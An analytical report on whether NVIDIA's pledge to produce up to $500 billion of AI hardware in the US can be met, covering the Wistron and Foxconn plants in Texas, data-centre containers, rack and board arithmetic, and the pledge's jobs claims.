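Foxconn also makes servers for Apple in Houston, so it is hard to tell how much of its spending there is for NVIDIA. In 2025 a Foxconn affiliate paid $142 million for four buildings at the Fairbanks Logistics Park in northwest Houston. CommercialSearch linked that purchase, and a reported plan to invest $450 million there, to NVIDIA's pledge. But the affiliate leased the buildings to Q-Edge, a Foxconn subsidiary that makes servers and motherboards for Apple's data centres, according to The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026).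 Q-Edge is now spending $71.9 million on an expansion due for completion in early 2027. Part of the park may still house work for NVIDIA, but without better evidence none of this money should count towards the pledge.

### Simulated factories and humanoid robots

Both manufacturers designed their Texas plants with "digital twins", detailed computer models of a factory that engineers can change before anyone installs a machine. Wistron's engineers used theirs to test the layout of the assembly lines and the order of steps, and to train workers. New employees in Texas also practise assembly with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which shows them each step and reduces the need for expert supervisors on every shift. This would help because Wistron could not hire people there who already knew the work.

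Wistron runs new systems under heavy load in burn-in rooms to expose faults. According to NVIDIA's customer story, a conventional simulation of the air and heat in such a room took 15 hours, while an AI model that approximates the physics takes 3.6 seconds, which is 15,000 times faster. However, NVIDIA sells the software, and the speedup is for one kind of study, not for plant construction. D1 still opened several months after the early-2026 date in CommercialSearch's report.

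In October 2025 Foxconn announced that its Houston plant would be among the first factories to use humanoid robots that run on Isaac GR00T N, NVIDIA's AI model for controlling robots. According to TrendForce, Foxconn and NVIDIA had been aiming for the first quarter of 2026 and favoured Houston because the plant was new and had plenty of space.

Foxconn's first step was much smaller than the announcement suggested. It planned to put "fewer than 10" humanoids on a Houston server line in mid-April 2026, a Foxconn engineer said in *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026). The robots have wheels instead of legs, and fixed grippers that workers would swap for different tasks. At a March conference, Foxconn showed them moving parts and fastening screws. The engineer had no timeline for harder jobs, and an executive at another automation company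 estimated that humanoids would need about three more years to work fully in real factories.

The Houston trial may not have taken place. In June 2026 NVIDIA wrote that Foxconn's wheeled humanoids were operating "in its factories", but did not name the factories. In October NVIDIA and Foxconn, whose formal name is Hon Hai, said that robots had raised the success rate of critical steps in assembling GB300 racks, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026). It is unclear whether those robots were humanoids or whether the factory was in Texas. Even if the trial did take place, ten robots fastening screws would make little difference to the output of a plant this size.

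### Data centres in containers

On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA assigned the Houston site a new product, containers built to its DSX POD design. Foxconn will be the first manufacturer to build them there, according to Yicai's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元，预计2027年初交付* (2026). Each container is a section of a data centre, ready to connect when it leaves the factory. It holds computing racks, network equipment, power distribution and liquid cooling, according to DIGITIMES's *Foxconn extends AI strategy to data center system integration* (2026).

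Foxconn will install and test Vera Rubin systems in the containers before shipping them, starting in early 2027. A container can be running as little as 14 days after it arrives if the customer has already prepared the site and secured its electricity supply, work that can take far longer. The containers' appeal is speed, because large data centres normally take years to build and face growing resistance over power, land and environmental effects. DIGITIMES's *鴻海搶頭香 德州廠2027年初量產NVIDIA Vera Rubin模組化AI貨櫃* (2026) describes this problem in the US and Europe.

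The containers matter to the pledge because they are complete systems. If Foxconn also assembles the racks in Houston, the plant will be doing what NVIDIA promised for it in April 2025, although the Vera Rubin dies will still come from Taiwan at first. If the racks arrive finished from Mexico or Taiwan, Houston will add only the container, the connections and the final tests.

### The 12-to-15-month test

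NVIDIA gave both Texas plants 12 to 15 months to ramp up mass production, a period that ended on 14 July 2026. Wistron met that deadline or missed it by too little to matter much. Its D1 plant entered mass production in July, on its customer's schedule according to TrendForce, and held its opening ceremony one week after the deadline. The plant was still far from full output, but NVIDIA had promised only a ramp-up by then.

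Foxconn almost certainly missed the deadline. NVIDIA still described the Houston factory as under construction three weeks later, which was four months after the end of the quarter in which GB300 production was supposed to start.

Both plants do worse if they are also judged on what they make. NVIDIA had promised "AI supercomputers", or racks, from both. D1 makes boards, and the only Houston product that NVIDIA named in its August update was a tray module. The DSX POD containers are the first complete systems with a production date at either plant, and that date is at least five months after the deadline.

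## What the $500 billion counts and whether it can be reached

The $500 billion is the value of the AI hardware NVIDIA plans to produce in the US, not money it will invest. At about $4 million a rack, that is 125,000 racks. The Texas plants are very unlikely to produce that many by April 2029, even if they reach the output their owners have announced. NVIDIA could get much closer to $500 billion if it counts the full price of every rack that any of its partners finishes in the US, including the parts made in Asia.

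### Sales, not spending

On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2025) explained that the figure was the total value of the goods NVIDIA expected to sell into the AI supply chain. It largely reflected the biggest cloud companies' plans to expand their data centres. So NVIDIA's customers would pay the $500 billion for machines.

In a March 2025 Financial Times interview, republished by The Irish Times (2025), Huang said that NVIDIA would probably buy half a trillion dollars' worth of electronics over four years and could make "several hundred billion of it" in the US. Less than four weeks later, NVIDIA pledged to produce up to half a trillion dollars' worth of AI infrastructure in the US alone.

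The April pledge may be smaller than Huang's March figure, although it looks bigger. The March figure was for purchases, which are a cost to NVIDIA, while the April figure is for goods at their selling price. In 2025 NVIDIA forecast a gross margin of about 73% for one quarter, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Forecasts $3–$4 Trillion AI Market, Driving Next Wave of Infrastructure*. At that margin, NVIDIA spends about 27 cents to make each dollar's worth of goods, so $500 billion of sales would need only about $135 billion of purchases. However, Huang may not have meant "procure" so precisely in March.

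Officials soon began describing the sales figure as an investment. The White House dropped "up to" on the first day but kept the verb "produce". In mid-April White House data listed NVIDIA's commitment as $200 billion, according to Fox Business' *Trump says he's attracted $7 trillion in private investments into the US*. By the end of the month the White House's *100 DAYS OF INVESTMENT* (2025) listed NVIDIA as a company that "will invest $500 billion". Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, included the same sum in a total of more than $5 trillion of investment commitments (Grabien, *Leavitt*). Trump was more accurate than his staff at least once, when he told a White House audience that Huang was "producing up to $500 billion over the next four years" (Gill, 2025).

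*President Trump Has Secured Trillions of Dollars in New Investments* (2026), from the White House, still contained the mistake in March 2026. It also lists TSMC, Amkor and Wistron separately, so it would count their factories twice even if NVIDIA's figure were an investment. It gives one cable maker's investment as "$689", which suggests that nobody checked the numbers carefully.

Some news outlets made the same error. ConstructConnect's headline was "NVIDIA Plans to Invest $500 Billion in US Manufacturing", and The Decoder also wrote that NVIDIA planned to "invest" the money. NVIDIA is partly to blame, because it wrote in an undated handout about its contribution to the US economy that it had "committed $500 billion to produce AI infrastructure", without "up to". It listed this beside two real investments, up to $100 billion in OpenAI and $5 billion in Intel, and then described the jobs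 that "these investments" would create. Investing $500 billion over four years would cost $125 billion a year, about seven times the $17.1 billion that the handout gives as NVIDIA's annual research spending.

The money committed to the named plants is much smaller, apart from TSMC's:

| Project | Commitment | Who is investing |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix | $265 billion | TSMC, for all its customers |
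| Amkor, Peoria | $7 billion | Amkor, with a federal subsidy |
| Wistron, Fort Worth | $761 million | Wistron |
| Foxconn, Houston | No reliable figure for NVIDIA's share | Foxconn |

Most of TSMC's total predates the pledge. Without TSMC, the table comes to less than $8 billion. NVIDIA is also putting its own money into American suppliers. Besides the $1.5 billion agreement with Amkor, it has a $2 billion partnership with Coherent, which makes lasers for data-centre networks (Boak, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang pledges AI will boost manufacturing jobs*). It may also invest up to $3.2 billion in the glass and fibre maker Corning, according to a headline on NVIDIA's *Building in America, for America*. The three deals total at most $6.7 billion, or 1.3% of $500 billion.

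### Other $500 billion figures

Several unrelated plans from the same period used the same figure. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Stargate, the data-centre venture led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, was starting with $100 billion and aiming for $500 billion. Unlike NVIDIA's figure, Stargate's is an investment, and it covers whole data centres. Apple pledged $500 billion in February 2025 and later raised the pledge to $600 billion.

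NVIDIA also forecast $500 billion in sales of Blackwell and Vera Rubin through the end of 2026. Huang later raised the forecast to more than $1 trillion through 2027, according to *Nvidia Projects Data Center Sales Exceeding $1 Trillion, Potentially $1.25 Trillion*. The forecast includes hardware made anywhere, so reaching it would not fulfil the pledge.

These figures overlap, so adding them together makes little sense. If Foxconn built a rack in Houston and Stargate bought it, the rack's price would count towards NVIDIA's pledge, NVIDIA's sales forecast and Stargate's investment.

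### How many racks and boards it would take

These estimates use the price Huang gave at the Fort Worth opening, $4 million for a GB300 system. At that price, $500 billion equals 125,000 racks. Each rack holds 36 superchip boards, with one CPU on each. Vera Rubin racks have the same number of CPUs, according to *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破* (杨, 2026). That makes 4.5 million boards, or about 94,000 a month for four years.

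NVIDIA has said only that Wistron's first Fort Worth plant, D1, is scaling up to "tens of thousands" of boards a month. The table uses 30,000 as an example.

| Monthly output | Racks a month | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 boards | 280 | $13 billion |
| 30,000 boards | 830 | $40 billion |
| 94,000 boards (the pledge, spread over four years) | 2,600 | $125 billion |
| 161,000 boards (the pledge, if production started in December 2026) | 4,460 | $214 billion |

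The last row starts from almost nothing because the Texas plants have made very little so far. Wistron began mass production only in July 2026. About 28 months remained in early December, so the US plants would have to produce $214 billion of hardware a year to reach $500 billion. For comparison, NVIDIA forecast revenue of $54 billion from all its products for one quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $216 billion.

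At 30,000 boards a month, D1 would make enough for about $93 billion of racks by April 2029. Wistron's second plant, D2, should have twice the capacity, so the two together could make 90,000 boards a month, close to the average the pledge requires. But they are starting too late to reach $500 billion. Even if both reached full output in December 2026, they would make enough boards for only $280 billion of racks by the deadline, and as of July D2 had no opening date.

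These estimates for Fort Worth are probably too high. Huang said D1 accounts for about 5% of NVIDIA's output. His sales forecast implies roughly $500 billion of sales in 2027, and 5% of that is $25 billion, or about 19,000 boards a month. The estimates also count the full price of each rack as Wistron's output, although D1 makes only the boards.

Foxconn will build nearly 500 Vera Rubin racks a month in Houston for its data-centre containers, according to Takahashi (2026), in *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy on the eve*. At $4 million each, that is $24 billion a year, or about $54 billion if Foxconn keeps that rate from early 2027 to April 2029. Vera Rubin racks may well cost more than the GB300, which would raise the total. But adding Houston's output to Fort Worth's could count some boards twice, because Foxconn may put Wistron's boards in its racks.

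The number of wafers is less of a problem. The 125,000 racks would need 9 million GPUs. At about 30 GPUs per wafer, that is 300,000 defect-free wafers, or 6,250 a month for four years. Defects would raise the number, and the CPUs and switches need wafers too. TSMC already processes tens of thousands of wafers a month in Arizona, though for all its customers, so N3 production and packaging are the tighter limits.

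### What counts as made in America

NVIDIA could come much closer to $500 billion by counting the full price of all AI servers and racks finished in the US. Foxconn builds AI servers in Wisconsin and California as well as Texas, and other companies also finish racks in the US. The total might well reach a few hundred billion dollars by 2029. But a $4 million rack would count in full even if its processors came from Taiwan, its memory came from South Korea, and only the final assembly took place in the US.

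A stricter method would count only the value that American factories add. No public source breaks down a rack's cost by country, but NVIDIA's margin allows a rough estimate. If about 73% of the price is NVIDIA's gross profit, only 27% pays for manufacturing. On $500 billion of sales, that is about $135 billion worldwide, much of which goes to plants in Asia. Manufacturing's real share may be somewhat higher, because a rack also includes other companies' parts, on which margins are usually lower.

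NVIDIA's gross profit also benefits the US, because it pays for chip design, which NVIDIA does mostly there. But NVIDIA would earn that profit even on a rack assembled in Mexico, so although the profit is part of an American-made rack's value, it isn't a benefit of making the rack in America.

Double counting is another risk. TSMC sells dies that go into Wistron's boards, which then go into racks, so adding up all the partners' sales would count the same die several times. NVIDIA does not explain in its announcements which method it uses. It gave no running total in its July 2026 posts, and none appears in press accounts of its December announcement.

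The pledge does not look binding either. Its wording is hedged, and NVIDIA's press releases include a general warning to investors. In an October 2025 release on American AI infrastructure, NVIDIA (2025) wrote that its forward-looking statements "are not guarantees of future performance" and that it had no duty to update them unless the law required it. That release did not mention the $500 billion, but the pledge is also a forward-looking statement.

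### How the wording changed

NVIDIA has kept the amount but stopped giving a deadline:

| Announcement | Amount | Deadline | Partners named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Up to half a trillion dollars | Within four years | TSMC, Foxconn, Wistron, Amkor, SPIL |
| July 2026 | Up to $500 billion | None | TSMC, Foxconn, Wistron, Amkor, Corning, Lumentum, Coherent |
| December 2026 | Up to $500 billion | None in press accounts | TSMC, Wistron, Amkor, Corning, Lumentum, Micron, Texas Instruments; Foxconn for containers |

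The missing deadline matters most, because without one NVIDIA can go on "planning" to produce $500 billion indefinitely. There is no sign that it formally withdrew the four-year limit, so April 2029 is still the fair date to judge it by. The undated handout mentions "the next four years", but it covers the OpenAI and Intel deals of September 2025, so that period, taken literally, would end after April 2029.

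By July 2026, SPIL, one of the two packaging companies in the original pledge, was no longer on the list. NVIDIA did not explain why. Most of the new companies supply parts. Corning makes optical fibre, and Lumentum and Coherent make the lasers that send data through it. Micron makes memory, and Texas Instruments makes simpler chips, many of them for managing power. These companies have American factories, and large AI data centres need fast optical links. But the longer list makes the pledge easier to meet if NVIDIA now counts fibre and lasers that its customers buy separately from the racks.

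NVIDIA has also changed the verb it uses. In its post on the Fort Worth opening, it wrote that it "has committed to manufacturing" up to $500 billion of AI platforms, which sounds firmer than "plans to produce". By December it was again describing a plan, but for "advanced computing infrastructure" instead of AI infrastructure.

### The jobs claims

In April 2025 NVIDIA expected manufacturing its chips and supercomputers to create "hundreds of thousands of jobs" over the coming decades. Its partners' own numbers are far lower. TSMC expects 6,000 direct manufacturing jobs at its first three Arizona fabs and Amkor more than 3,500 at its campus, according to 张. Wistron was aiming for 1,000 by the end of 2026. Excluding Foxconn, the total is about 10,500 jobs. That is around 5% of 200,000, the lowest number that "hundreds of thousands" could mean. Many of TSMC's workers will also make chips for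 other customers.

Electronics plants this automated need few workers for the value they produce. If D1 makes 30,000 boards a month with 1,000 employees, making boards for the whole pledge over four years would take about 3,100 people. If it makes 10,000 a month with the same staff, the pledge would take about 9,400.

NVIDIA's later claims cover much more of the economy. In July 2026 it cited an estimate by Public First, a consultancy, that infrastructure with NVIDIA chips was supporting over 100,000 US jobs and that demand for NVIDIA's AI products would add $485 billion to GDP in 2026. Public First used multipliers from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. These estimate how much extra activity a dollar of spending creates at suppliers, but not how many of the workers would otherwise have had jobs elsewhere.

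Dividing the GDP estimate by the jobs estimate gives $4.85 million per job, roughly 25 times the output of an average American worker. The ratio is this high mainly because the GDP estimate covers more. According to NVIDIA's footnotes, it starts from all the investment in American AI infrastructure that Public First attributes to NVIDIA, while the jobs estimate starts only from work on site. Neither estimate is a count of jobs that the pledge created.

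NVIDIA (2026) made a still broader claim in December 2026, writing that projected US data-centre investment in 2026 "could support" more than 300,000 American manufacturing jobs and linking to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The figure covers all American data centres, including those that use rival chips, and all the factories that supply them. In the release's summary, NVIDIA made the stronger claim that it and its partners were "contributing to over 300,000 American manufacturing jobs".

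The list of projects in that announcement is similarly broad. Micron expects its US investments to support more than 90,000 jobs and Texas Instruments more than 60,000, but both companies sell chips for many products besides AI servers. Corning expects just over 3,000 jobs at three new plants. Coherent's estimate of 1,000 jobs in Sherman, Texas, includes construction workers, and only about 550 are in manufacturing, engineering and technical roles, according to Boak.

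So the 300,000 may be a reasonable estimate for the whole data-centre boom, but it is not evidence that NVIDIA has kept its promise on jobs.

### The sceptics and what has happened since

Gil Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst who attributed the move to Trump's pressure, told Reuters that the $500 billion figure was "likely hyperbole" and compared it to Apple's promise.

Scott Bickley, another analyst, was more critical of the jobs claim. In GIXtools' *Nvidia lays out plans to build AI supercomputers in the US*, he called the plan a "job killer, not a job enabler", because NVIDIA wanted to fill the plants with robots. He also pointed out that most final server assembly was in Mexico, where labour costs much less, and thought the announcement was probably a way to delay tariffs while NVIDIA started building automated plants.

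Bickley was right to doubt the number of jobs, but "job killer" is an exaggeration. Wistron has hired more than 500 people for work it previously did outside the US, and Foxconn's planned robot trial in Houston involved fewer than ten humanoids. Labour costs also matter less than his comparison with Mexico suggests. If D1's 1,000 workers each cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $100 million, or 0.25% of the value of the racks that 30,000 boards a month would fill. At 10,000 boards a month, the share would still be less than 1%. The cost of American labour is therefore unlikely to stop NVIDIA from assembling its systems in the US, though this estimate excludes the cost of building and equipping the plants.

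Like many corporate pledges at the time, NVIDIA's was only partly new. Fortune reported that Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at City Index, still saw it as a win for Trump because manufacturing was moving back to the US. Her reasoning applies more to the Texas plants than to TSMC's.

The best reply to Luria is the growth in demand. In March 2025 Bloomberg Intelligence expected the largest cloud companies to spend $371 billion that year on AI facilities and computing. The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and could roughly double that in 2026, according to a paper by the economists Jessica and Jonathan Wachter that Boak cites. Takahashi reports that Ian Buck, an NVIDIA vice president, put investment in the sector at $600 billion for 2026. By NVIDIA's own forecast, $500 billion is now about one year of its sales.

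So selling $500 billion of hardware is no longer implausible, and Luria was too sceptical about that. It is less clear that NVIDIA can make that much in the US. By Hsiao's figures, the US imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $286 billion. That rate is seven times what D1 would contribute at 30,000 boards a month. Strong demand also gives NVIDIA a reason to keep every Asian plant running while it adds American ones, so US production could grow quickly and still be a small share of the total.
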